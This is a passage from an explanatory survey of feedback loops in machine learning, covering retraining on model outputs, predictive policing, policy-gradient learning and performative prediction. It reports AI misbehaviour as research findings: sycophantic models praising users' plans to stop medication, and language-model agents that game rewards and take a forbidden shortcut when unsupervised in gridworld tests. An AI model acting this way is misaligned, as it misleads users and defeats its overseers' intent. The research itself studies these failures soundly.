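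- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or flattering agreement
- misanthropy
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia
- "misalignment", which the examples expressed as reckless financial advice

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of the trait in each model's answers to twelve questions on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model trained to have the trait.

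The team used three kinds of training. Supervised training on chat answers and training on free-form documents both teach a model to reproduce text. The third, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. In the main supervised and document experiments, each round restarted from the original model, so the trait could pass on only through the data. The main preference experiment continued from the previous round's model. Further experiments swapped these starting points:

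| Training | Each round starts from | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Original model | Usually persisted or faded; a few fragile cases of amplification |
| Chat answers (hopelessness only) | Previous model | Much the same |
| Documents | Original model | Amplified in 12 of 270 runs |
| Documents (one model only) | Previous model | No significant amplification |
| Preferences | Previous model | Amplified across a wide range of settings |
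| Preferences | Original model | Mostly no amplification |

In the chat experiments, results depended on small differences in the amount of data. "Lucky" grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40. With 26 initial examples, it nearly vanished by the sixth round. With 250 or 1,000 samples per round, "bliss" stayed roughly level, and in other runs with enough data it lasted for 20 rounds without growing. This fits the identity quite well. A model that restarts and trains on only a few examples moves only part of the way towards them, so the trait tends to fade. With more examples, the model copies them more fully and the gain approaches 1.

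The researchers also repeated runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the same first model but changed the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they also retrained the first model, it grew in only 1 of 170. The second result makes the growth look somewhat more fragile than it is, because many of those retrained models probably never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the initial examples from just 14 to 16 raised the first model's score from about 5 to about 40.

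Of the 12 cases in the document experiments, five involved bliss, five pessimism about Nvidia and two misalignment. In the examples the team examined most closely, which came from a 32-billion-parameter model, traits grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Some of these cases recurred under different training settings, so they can't all be dismissed as flukes.

### Why preference training was different

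DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy called the reference. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the penalty is

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺) / π_ref(*y*⁺) ) − log( π(*y*⁻) / π_ref(*y*⁻) ) ] )

where π and π_ref are the probabilities given by the model and the reference, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The constant β controls how closely training holds the model to the reference.

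Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. In the continual version, the latest model was also the starting point and the reference. The two ratios between the model and the reference are therefore 1 at the start of each round, and the push towards the preferred answers is as strong as it was at the start of the previous round. β limits how far the model can move from the reference in one round, but the next round's reference is the model that round produced.

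"Lucky" grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. "Lucky" still grew reliably when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back, which is closer to how a company might update a product. When each round restarted from the original model, "lucky" and misanthropy did not increase significantly. Roe and colleagues conclude that restarting "eliminates" amplification. This is slightly too strong, because they found an exception with 600 pairs per round and a constant learning rate, though even there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

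The table suggests that continuing from the previous model isn't enough to cause amplification, since continual document training showed no amplification. It also took a preference, which the experiment built in by always choosing the newest model's answer, whatever it contained. The result therefore shows what would happen if users consistently favoured a trait, but not how often they do. Sycophancy is an obvious candidate for such a trait, though the preference experiments did not include it.

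As a trait grew, the text usually deteriorated. One model with a nearly perfect "lucky" score mostly produced strings of lucky emojis, and models with growing hopelessness repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this deterioration as a natural safeguard, since people would notice a broken model. It also raises doubts about the scores, because repeating lucky emojis may not reflect a stronger belief in luck. The safeguard was weaker in the cases that matter most. Sycophantic models stayed fluent on the surface while praising users' plans to stop taking medication. Under continual preference training, coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became very short.

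Roe and colleagues cite earlier work that suggested the opposite. In one study, a political bias grew as GPT-2, a much older model, trained repeatedly on its own documents. They also cite a mathematical argument that repeated training must amplify biases in a model's *prior*, its tendencies before it sees the data. The findings may be compatible. Roe's team implanted traits that the original model mostly lacked and then kept returning to that model, which pulled behaviour back towards the original. The same pull would strengthen a bias that the original model already had. The team's experiments used small datasets and models from only two families, so they can't establish what would happen in the training of a leading commercial model.

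### Whether self-training adds new abilities

To favour correct answers, developers often have a model attempt many problems, keep the attempts that pass a test, and train the model on those. The model usually gets better, but it could be learning to solve new problems or just becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve with enough tries.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested whether training on its own outputs only brings out ability a model already has ("amplifies") or builds new ability on top of it ("compounds"). The model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, saw two examples of a transformation of text, such as names or dates, and had to write a short program that performed it. An exact checker ran each program on further examples. The model trained on its own programs that passed, then repeated the process. No stronger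 model supplied answers, so any new ability would have had to come from the loop itself.

The test varied the number of attempts. More attempts won't help if the model cannot solve a problem, but they will eventually produce a solution that it finds only rarely. The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one correct attempt. The hard set included programs with more parts than the starting model had seen in training.

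| | Easy, 8 attempts | Easy, 64 attempts | Hard, 8 attempts | Hard, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The retrained model had a higher success rate than the starting model with 8 attempts, but a lower one with 64. The starting model also did better with 64 attempts in all four independent repeats of the training, on both the easy and the hard tasks. Self-training had made some rare solutions common but made even rarer ones less likely. The gains also shrank from the first round to the second. Averaged over the four repeats, success with 8 attempts rose by 7.2 and then 1.9 percentage points on the easy tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on the hard ones.

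The selection formula offers one explanation. Keeping only correct programs can multiply the odds of a rare solution many times over, but a solution with zero probability never appears and so can't be selected. The loss of very rare solutions resembles the early stage of model collapse, even though every program in the training data was correct.

The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants one good answer. In the run shown above, success on the first attempt rose from 25.5 to 38 per cent on the easy tasks, which is a real improvement however the model achieved it.

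The experiment covered a single small model, one kind of task and two rounds of training. Strozzi also points to contrary evidence from ProRL, a much longer course of reinforcement learning, whose developers reported that their model solved problems the original had failed at every attempt. He warns that a model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails every trial in a small sample. In the text-transformation tasks, some types of problem that looked impossible after a handful of trials were solved between 5 and 38 per cent of the time in a larger sample. This is a good reason to check claims like ProRL's carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Strozzi's loop did nothing to encourage the model to explore, and he accepts that other kinds of feedback might give a different result.

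### Restarting, marking and filtering

Restarting from the original model removes what earlier rounds left in the weights but not what they left in the data, which is why "bliss" could last for 20 rounds in models that restarted every time. Under preference training, restarting limits a trait to roughly what one round can add. It also removes useful changes from earlier rounds, unless the model can relearn them from the data. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. They also suggest, but have not tested, alternating those rounds with supervised training on a fixed, carefully chosen dataset.

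A more direct approach is to keep the model's outputs out of its training data. To do that, developers need to know the data's *provenance*, or where each item came from. They can record everything the model produces and look for matches, or they can add a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern, as the model writes. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half at each position and the model slightly favours one half. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, give or take 7. A passage with 140 is almost certainly watermarked. The signal is much weaker in short passages, and paraphrasing or translating the text removes much of the pattern. A developer also can't detect another company's watermark without access to its detector.

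Even a perfect record of past outputs does not completely solve the problem, as Racca and colleagues show with a mathematical game. An opponent secretly picks a language, which here means an infinite set of valid strings, and reveals valid strings one by one. The generator must eventually produce only valid strings it hasn't seen. In the "replay" version, the opponent may also show the generator its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, without saying which they are.

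A generator can avoid learning from its own outputs by ignoring any string it has already produced, but this can discard real evidence. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, and the language contains either all the positive numbers, or the positive numbers up to some limit together with zero and all the negative numbers. The generator receives 1 to 10 and outputs 11. If 11 then appears in the data, it could be a genuine example or the generator's own output returned by the opponent. The opponent can keep returning outputs, so the generator receives ever more distinct numbers without gaining any information about the limit.

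Without replay, a generator can be guaranteed to succeed on each language in this collection after a certain number of distinct examples, where the number may depend on the language. Racca and colleagues prove that no generator has this guarantee with replay. However, replay does no harm when a single number of examples is enough for every language in a collection, because the generator can safely repeat the first example until it has seen that many. If the languages can be put in a numbered list, a generator can also still succeed eventually, with no limit on how long it takes, provided the opponent reveals every valid string at some point.

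The second result uses a method called Witness Protection, in which the generator avoids producing the strings that would distinguish one candidate language from another. If one of those strings later appears in the data, it must be genuine rather than the generator's own output. A chatbot using this method would have to stay silent on exactly the questions where its developers most need outside evidence, which is impractical.

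Replay does the most damage when the generator has to output a whole language at each step and the opponent can replay anything in it. The generator then cannot succeed even on some finite collections of languages. This setting is somewhat like releasing a model's weights, after which other people can generate text that the developer has no record of. However, all these results assume a worst-case opponent, and text on the internet is not deliberately chosen to confuse a model in training.

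An imperfect filter can still eliminate the trait. In the simple selection model, suppose 20 per cent of the available data come from outside, the rest are selected outputs of the model, and *k* is 1.5. Without a filter, the trait settles at 40 per cent. A filter that removes half of the model's outputs raises the outside share to one third, which is exactly the threshold, and one that removes more than half makes the trait die out.

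This works only if the filter catches outputs with the trait as reliably as those without it. Suppose it misses 30 per cent of outputs with the trait and 20 per cent of the others, perhaps because the trait makes the text look more human. An output with the trait is then 1.5 times as likely to get through, so the filter also selects for the trait. If users already favour the trait by a factor of 1.5, the combined ratio is 2.25, and the outside share needed to remove the trait rises from one third to more than half.

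## Learning only about the options one chose

Some systems select the data they learn from through their own decisions, whereas users and filters select among a model's outputs after it has produced them. A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan, and an employer sees only the work of the people it hires. If the bank wrongly rejects a group of applicants, it gets no repayment data that would reveal the mistake. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols, creating a feedback loop simple enough to work out exactly.

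### Patrols and recorded crime

Residents report some incidents, and police discover others, but only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in district A and each black ball for one in district B. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

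If a visit is equally likely to uncover a crime in either district, the records should split evenly between them, but nothing in the process moves them toward an even split. If 60 per cent of the balls are red, on average 60 per cent of the new balls will be red, so the loop gain is 1. The share shifts by chance during the early draws and settles as the urn fills. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. An urn that starts with 609 red and 379 black balls, the incident counts for two areas of Oakland, would end up close to 62 per cent red even if the areas had identical crime rates.

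If a visit uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B, the odds that the next recorded incident comes from B are 1.1 times B's current odds in the urn. This factor of 1.1 acts like the selection ratio in retraining, and it applies whatever the urn's mix. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, B eventually receives all the patrols, although it has only 52 per cent of the crime.

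The runaway can take a very long time, because the urn keeps every ball and each new one matters less than the last. Leaving chance aside, the ratio of B's records to A's doubles only when A's own count has grown about a thousandfold. If a system learned only from the latest round of records, the odds in favour of B would grow by a factor of 1.1 each round, and B's share would go from half to over 90 per cent in 25 rounds. Discarding old records therefore speeds up the runaway. When Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of vanishing per day and used estimated rates of drug use in the two Oakland areas, the urn headed towards sending every patrol to the area with the higher rate within 1,000 simulated days, although a fair allocation would have sent 56.7 per cent of patrols there.

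Residents' reports act as outside data if people report crime at the same rate wherever the patrols go. If reported and discovered incidents carry equal weight, the long-run share for B in the 10 and 11 per cent example is 53.6 per cent. The paper emphasises that reports reduce the error without removing it, but here the remaining error is only about one percentage point. Whether further correction is needed depends mostly on how independent the reports are of the patrols.

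### Weighting by the chance of looking

The correction counts an incident for more if the police were unlikely to be there to see it. Let *pᵢ* be the probability of a patrol in district *i*, and λ*ᵢ* the probability that a visit uncovers a crime. If each discovered incident counts as 1/*pᵢ*, the expected addition to the records per day is

*pᵢ* × λ*ᵢ* × (1/*pᵢ*) = λ*ᵢ*

The patrol probability cancels, so the records no longer depend on where the officer tends to go. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published for sample surveys in 1952.

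Suppose A receives 90 per cent of 1,000 patrols, and a visit to either district uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time. The officer will discover about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 100 for each. Ensign and colleagues mainly used an equivalent method that discards incidents at random, dropping 90 per cent of those from A and 10 per cent of those from B, which leaves about nine of each. Either change leads the urn to the right answer:

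| Crime found per visit, A and B | What enters the records | B's share of crime | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | Discovered incidents | 50% | Anything; depends on the starting balls and chance |
| 10% and 11% | Discovered incidents | 52.4% | 100% |
| 10% and 11% | Discovered and reported incidents, equal weight | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 11% | Discovered incidents, inversely weighted | 52.4% | 52.4% |

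Weighting makes the counts noisier. In the example with 1,000 patrols, chance typically moves the weighted count by about 10 for A but by about 30 for B, because B's figure rests on so few visits. If B received 1 per cent of the patrols, a single incident there would count as 100. Weighting fails completely if an area has no chance of a visit. PredPol, the commercial system that Ensign and colleagues simulated, was designed to send officers to the areas with the highest predictions, which would leave other areas with no chance of a visit. The simulation therefore had to replace that rule with a random draw. With its inputs filtered, PredPol's predictions then hovered around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

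The model's most important omission is bias in what officers record once they arrive. It assumes that a visit uncovers crime at the true rate. If officers stop more people in one district, or make arrests there for things they ignore elsewhere, weighting by patrol probability will preserve that bias. The model also has only two districts and treats all crimes alike. Its crime rates stay fixed, so patrols neither deter nor provoke crime, whereas some systems, such as recommenders that change their users' tastes, alter what they measure.

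Field evidence is hard to interpret for a related reason. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) describes a trial that compared arrests by race on days when human analysts picked 20 hotspots and days when an algorithm did. If the analysts also work from past records, the comparison would not reveal a feedback loop that affects both methods.

### How a reinforcement learner commits too early

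A reinforcement learner is in the officer's position at every step, since it receives a reward only for the action it took. *Policy-gradient* methods, which are the usual choice for language models, adjust the policy's probabilities directly after each reward. Suppose a policy chooses action A with probability *p* and action B otherwise, and let *L* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) be the log-odds of A. With reward *r* and step size α, the update is

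after choosing A: *L* ← *L* + 2α(*r* − *b*)(1 − *p*)

after choosing B: *L* ← *L* − 2α(*r* − *b*)*p*

The *baseline*, *b*, is a reference level that the learner subtracts from the reward. If there is no baseline (*b* = 0) and all rewards are positive, whichever action the learner takes becomes more likely.

Suppose both actions always earn a reward of 1 and α is 0.5. The policy starts at 50 per cent and happens to choose A, which raises A's probability to 62 per cent. Choosing A again would raise it to 71 per cent, while choosing B would lower it to 47 per cent. The less likely action gets a larger increase when it is chosen, which on average offsets its being chosen less often. As in the urn with equal crime rates, the loop preserves whatever preference arose by chance.

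If one action is better, early bad luck can leave the learner stuck on the worse one. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave two actions rewards of 1 and 0 and set the baseline at −1, which has the same effect as rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. They used the *natural* policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the chosen action and so keeps changing the policy quickly even when it is nearly certain. In three sets of 100 runs, each with a larger step size than the last, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs ended on the worse action.

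It may seem that the learner must try the better action sooner or later. Whether it does depends on how fast the chance of trying it shrinks. If that chance is 1/10, then 1/20, then 1/40 and so on, the probability of never trying the better action again is

(1 − 1/10)(1 − 1/20)(1 − 1/40) … ≈ 0.81

If the probability of trying the better action shrinks more slowly, as 1/10, 1/11, 1/12, …, the probability of never trying it is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × …, which falls to zero, so the learner is certain to try it at some point. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) shows that the natural gradient without a baseline can shrink this probability so quickly that the learner may never try the better action.

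The ordinary policy gradient is less prone to permanent error, but it can still stay stuck for a very long time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on other outcomes. With two actions, the average gradient towards the better action is about 250 times smaller when the policy chooses the worse action 99.9 per cent of the time than when it chooses each half the time.

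### Baselines, exploration and entropy

A common baseline is the average reward that the current policy earns. When two actions are equally good, subtracting this baseline gives both a score of zero, which stops the random drift between them. If a worse action dominates, the average is close to that action's reward, so repeating it barely reinforces it. The chance of trying other actions then falls slowly enough that the learner eventually tries a better one, which scores above the average. Mei and colleagues prove that the natural gradient with this baseline converges to the best action with probability 1.

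A high baseline makes the learner less likely to repeat the action it has just taken, which slows learning but makes the learner hard to trap. Noise reduction, the usual textbook justification for baselines, cannot be the explanation here, because the noise in these updates has no upper limit with or without the baseline. Chung and colleagues even constructed a three-action case in which the baseline that minimised noise could trap the learner, while a noisier one never did.

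The guaranteed result can take a long time to reach. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, Mei and colleagues started the policy with an 88 per cent preference for an action worth 0.95, when the best action was worth 0.97. The policy took about 8 million steps to escape that preference. The theory also uses the policy's true average reward, which a real learner has to estimate.

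*Exploration* means trying actions that the policy does not favour. A learner can, for example, choose at random 10 per cent of the time and divide each update by the probability with which it chose the action. This division is the same correction as in the policing case. Chung and colleagues prove that this method leads to the best action with any bounded baseline, provided random choices do not become rare too quickly. But every random choice risks a bad result, and the weighting adds noise. For a language model, random choices among tokens mostly produce gibberish. The weight for a whole text is also the product of the weights for its tokens, so a 1 per cent difference at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to a factor of about 21,000.

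An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for being unpredictable. Entropy is −Σ π(*y*) log π(*y*), summed over all possible outputs *y*, and it is highest when all of them are equally likely. If the bonus has weight τ, the best policy is

π(*y*) ∝ exp(*r*(*y*) / τ)

Equally good outputs now get equal probability, so the bonus reduces chance preferences instead of preserving them. But it also gives some probability to every bad output, and a language model can produce a great many of those. If there are two correct answers with reward 1 and a million wrong ones with reward 0, the best policy is right 99.9 per cent of the time with τ = 0.05 but only 4 per cent of the time with τ = 0.1.

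This sensitivity is a common complaint. *STARE* (2026), which proposes a finer-grained method, notes that entropy regularisation depends heavily on its coefficient, and that sampling at a higher temperature only delays the loss of variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) says that the classical remedies make training unstable and limit reward improvement.

### Language-model agents in gridworlds

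The learners in these examples have only a few actions and no prior knowledge. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested whether capable models also commit too early, using text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small puzzles from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. One puzzle involves tampering, with a tile that falsifies what the agent observes. The prompt showed the grid and the four possible moves but did not state the goal. Some puzzles have both an observed reward, which the agent trains on, and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

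They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the puzzles. They used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several attempts (here four) from the same starting point and scores each against the group's average, which serves as a built-in baseline. Before training, all the models did badly and showed no gap like the one that appeared later.

| Puzzle | Intended behaviour | What the trained models did |
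|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | Complete laps of a track | Stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile; at 7 and 14 billion parameters, observed reward was about 22 and hidden reward about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden shortcut even when nobody is watching | Took the shortcut; at 14 billion parameters, observed reward was about 40 and hidden reward about 25 |
| Island Navigation | Reach a goal without entering water | Walked into the water, except in one run of the largest model |
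| Distributional Shift | Reach a goal after the obstacles move | Succeeded at all sizes |

Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid heads for the nearest reward, and GRPO strengthens that strategy before any attempt has found a better one. A strategy that the model tries 1 per cent of the time appears in only about 4 per cent of groups of four attempts.

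This explanation fits Island Navigation best. Reaching the goal earned far more than drowning, but drowning early earned more than wandering, because each further step carried a small penalty. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut does earn more reward when nobody is watching, so an agent that had tried both routes many times would still have learned to take it. The explanation is also doubtful for Boat Race. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the puzzle earned an observed reward of 24, barely more than the 22 for stepping back and forth, although its hidden reward was 48. Better exploration could have helped the trained agents discover the laps, but they would have had little reason to prefer laps to stepping back and forth.

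An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the behaviour unchanged, and one of 0.1 made the output nonsensical. Çağatan and Zhao point out that the bonus encourages variety in single tokens, whereas a lap requires the agent to follow a different route for many moves. If an alternative route takes eight moves and the policy gives each a 10 per cent chance, the agent will complete it on average once in 100 million attempts. The models also wrote out their thoughts before each move, so they could probably earn much of the bonus by varying their wording.

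Scoring individual steps did not help either, nor did showing the model more of its past moves. A prompt that encouraged exploration worked only until the agent found the shortcut. The experiments covered only two entropy coefficients, included at most three runs for each of the larger models, and ended the largest models' training early on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor, so the results do not rule out that a better-tuned entropy bonus would help in Island Navigation.

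### Losing variety among correct answers

Much recent language model training uses *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks whether an answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) observes that this reward does not depend on how a model divides its attempts among correct solutions, so a model that always uses one correct method scores the same as one that uses ten.

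GRPO does change the division, though. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 40 per cent of attempts and by method B in 20 per cent, and fails in the rest. Ten attempts will on average contain four As, two Bs and four failures, with an average score of 0.6. Each correct attempt is 0.4 above average, so A receives a total push of 1.6 and B only 0.8. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, although both methods are always right. In the earlier example with two actions, the pushes cancelled on average. Here failures lose probability, and the more common method gains more of it. When all attempts succeed, every score equals the average, and the split stays where it is.

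Lochab and colleagues tested GRPO on a small artificial policy that started with equal chances of giving each of three correct answers. They found that GRPO amplified whichever answer happened to come up more often, until it dominated. They call the loss of the other answers irreversible, but that word is probably too strong for a real network, as it was for the rare expressions lost in retraining.

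They propose an extra term that shifts some of the reinforcement towards underrepresented correct answers. Unlike a general entropy bonus, it does not reward wrong answers for being different. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Success on a single attempt stayed competitive.

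Strozzi's self-trained model also became more reliable on the first attempt while losing rare solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a model with this kind of loss may still have learned something new from training. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time already has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Further training on that problem can hardly raise that chance, but it can keep narrowing the range of methods the model uses. The resulting losses could hide gains on other problems.

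The narrowing may eventually damage accuracy as well. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families with five versions of this kind of reinforcement learning. In every version, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to training concentrating on one strategy per problem, when good accuracy across varied problems requires keeping several available.

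Two of the five versions included a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a standard safeguard. With the common form of the penalty, at strength β, the best policy is

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

If two strategies earn the same reward, the penalty preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. But if one earns 0.1 more and the penalty's weight β is 0.02, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 148. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed penalty cannot prevent the model from concentrating on higher-reward strategies when the difference in reward is large enough relative to β.

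Their remedy is to have another language model write several possible methods for each problem before training. The policy then practises with all of them, while an added term keeps any one from dominating. This beat the other versions by up to 13.4 percentage points in one model family and 11.5 in the other. Their theory of collapse relies on particular assumptions about step size and answer length, and it allows for occasional runs that never collapse.

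## Changing the people and conditions that supply the data

In the patrol model, the officer's choices changed only what the police recorded, but many predictions also change the outcome itself. If a platform expects a video to be popular and therefore shows it to more people, more people will watch it. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues described this effect with a general mathematical framework called *performative prediction*, in which the data a model receives depend on the model in use.

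### When retraining settles down

The simplest case involves a single number. Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes the average visitor will spend on a video. Visitors would spend *s* minutes on it without any promotion, and every predicted minute adds *b* minutes, because the platform gives videos with high predictions a better position. If the current prediction is *fₜ*, visitors spend *s* + *bfₜ* minutes, and a model retrained on that outcome predicts

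*fₜ₊₁* = *s* + *bfₜ*

This is a one-video version of a model that Hardt uses to study retraining. With *s* = 2, *b* = 0.5 and a first prediction of 10 minutes, the next predictions are 7, 5.5 and 4.75, approaching *s* / (1 − *b*) = 4. Each round multiplies the distance from 4 by *b*, so *b* is the loop gain. With *b* = 1.2, the predictions go from 10 to 14, 18.8 and 24.6, and keep rising until something outside the formula stops them, such as the length of the video.

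A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that follow from its own use gives the same model again. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. Retraining is certain to converge to a stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the training penalty, and γ measures how sharply the penalty curves upwards around its minimum. The ratio εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain. With squared error as the penalty, β and γ are equal in the video example, so the condition is that *b* lies between −1 and 1. The proof requires the penalty to curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The training penalties of neural networks generally don't, so for most modern models the condition is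 only a guide.

A stable model may still be a poor one. Suppose video A has *s* = 2 and *b* = 0.8, while video B has *s* = 3 and *b* = 0.5. The stable predictions are 10 minutes for A and 6 for B. Both match what visitors actually do, so checking their accuracy would reveal no fault. But the platform ranks A first, and visitors would spend longer on B if the platform promoted neither.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that a stable point can even be the worst one available. They judge a model by its *performative risk*, the average penalty it incurs on the data that follow from its own use:

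PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

In their example, θ is a single number, every data point is *z* = εθ, and the penalty ℓ is −βθ*z* + (γ/2)θ². Retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, while the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −1 to 1. Retraining then shrinks θ by a quarter each round, towards 0, but the performative risk is −θ²/4, which is highest at 0 and lowest at the ends of the range. Every round makes the model worse because training treats the data as fixed, when they actually move with the model. Retraining converges to this highest-risk point whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

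The example is artificial, but it shows why Miller and colleagues recommend a different procedure, in which the developers first estimate how the model changes the data and then choose a model that takes this effect into account. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough for the estimate in the simplest cases. When the video predictions go from 10 to 7 to 5.5, the second change is half the first, so *b* is 0.5 and the developers can go straight to 4. This works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. If a school holiday also increases viewing, the ratio no longer reflects the model's influence alone.

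### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

Social scientists studied such effects long before machine learning. In his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because a rumour of its failure leads depositors to withdraw their money. A forecast of either failure or survival comes true if people believe it, so both outcomes are stable, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

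In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a pollster whose forecasts influence voters can still, in principle, publish a correct one if the pollster knows how voters will react. If the result changes smoothly as the forecast moves from 0 to 100 per cent, at least one forecast must equal the result it brings about. Such a forecast is the same idea as a performatively stable model.

Other forecasts undermine themselves, as when a navigation app recommends a road and drivers crowd onto it. Suppose a forecast speed of *f* leads to an actual speed of 110 − 1.2*f* kilometres an hour. A forecast of 50 would be correct, but retraining from a forecast of 60 produces 38, then 64.4, then 32.7, with a larger error each time. Training on equal parts of the last two rounds of data would shrink the errors, and the forecast would settle at 50. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove more generally, in *Tight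 Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, that using data from earlier rounds lets retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

Old data are less helpful against a self-fulfilling loop. In the video example with *b* = 1.2, averaging two rounds only slows the runaway. To stop it, Hardt penalises large predictions by adding δ*f*² to the squared error, which divides the loop gain by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5 the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the prediction settles at about 6.7 minutes. Visitors then spend 10 minutes on the video, so the prediction is stable but always a third too low. If *b* is the same for every video, the ranking is unaffected because the penalty scales all the predictions alike, but if *b* varies, the order can still be wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that some methods for reaching stability may favour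 models whose data vary less, which can increase bias.

Acting on a forecast can make it false, and whether that is good depends on what the forecast predicts. A collision warning succeeds when the driver brakes and avoids the predicted crash. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a medical case in which a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients had received more aggressive care. If doctors had relied on that rating and treated these patients less aggressively, the prediction would have become false and patients would have been harmed.

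### When a learner exploits its influence

In these examples the model affects people as a side effect of being in use. A learner might also affect them because doing so improves its score. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in a system's inputs that its own outputs cause. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its readers easier to predict. This complicates the advice to take influence into account, because minimising the recommender's performative risk would favour more predictable readers, which is probably not what its designers want.

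Krueger and colleagues say an *incentive* for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise measured performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It might not pursue even a revealed incentive, for example because the task is too hard.

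Training a language model on existing human text gives it no incentive to influence that text, because its predictions can't change what people have already written. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum post, calls such training "consequence-blind". The post adds that this is only partly true once the training text comes from language models or reflects their influence.

Krueger and colleagues designed two simple tests to find out which training methods reveal an incentive. In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so predicting 0 for both gives the lowest average error in any single round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance from the error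 in the next. A learner meant to predict well in each round should ignore this opportunity.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round but costs 1 in the next. A learner that always defects therefore averages −½, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained the learner on its immediate reward only. It passed the test if it defected, since that meant it was not acting on its influence over later rounds. ("Cooperation" is a failure here, despite the pleasant name.)

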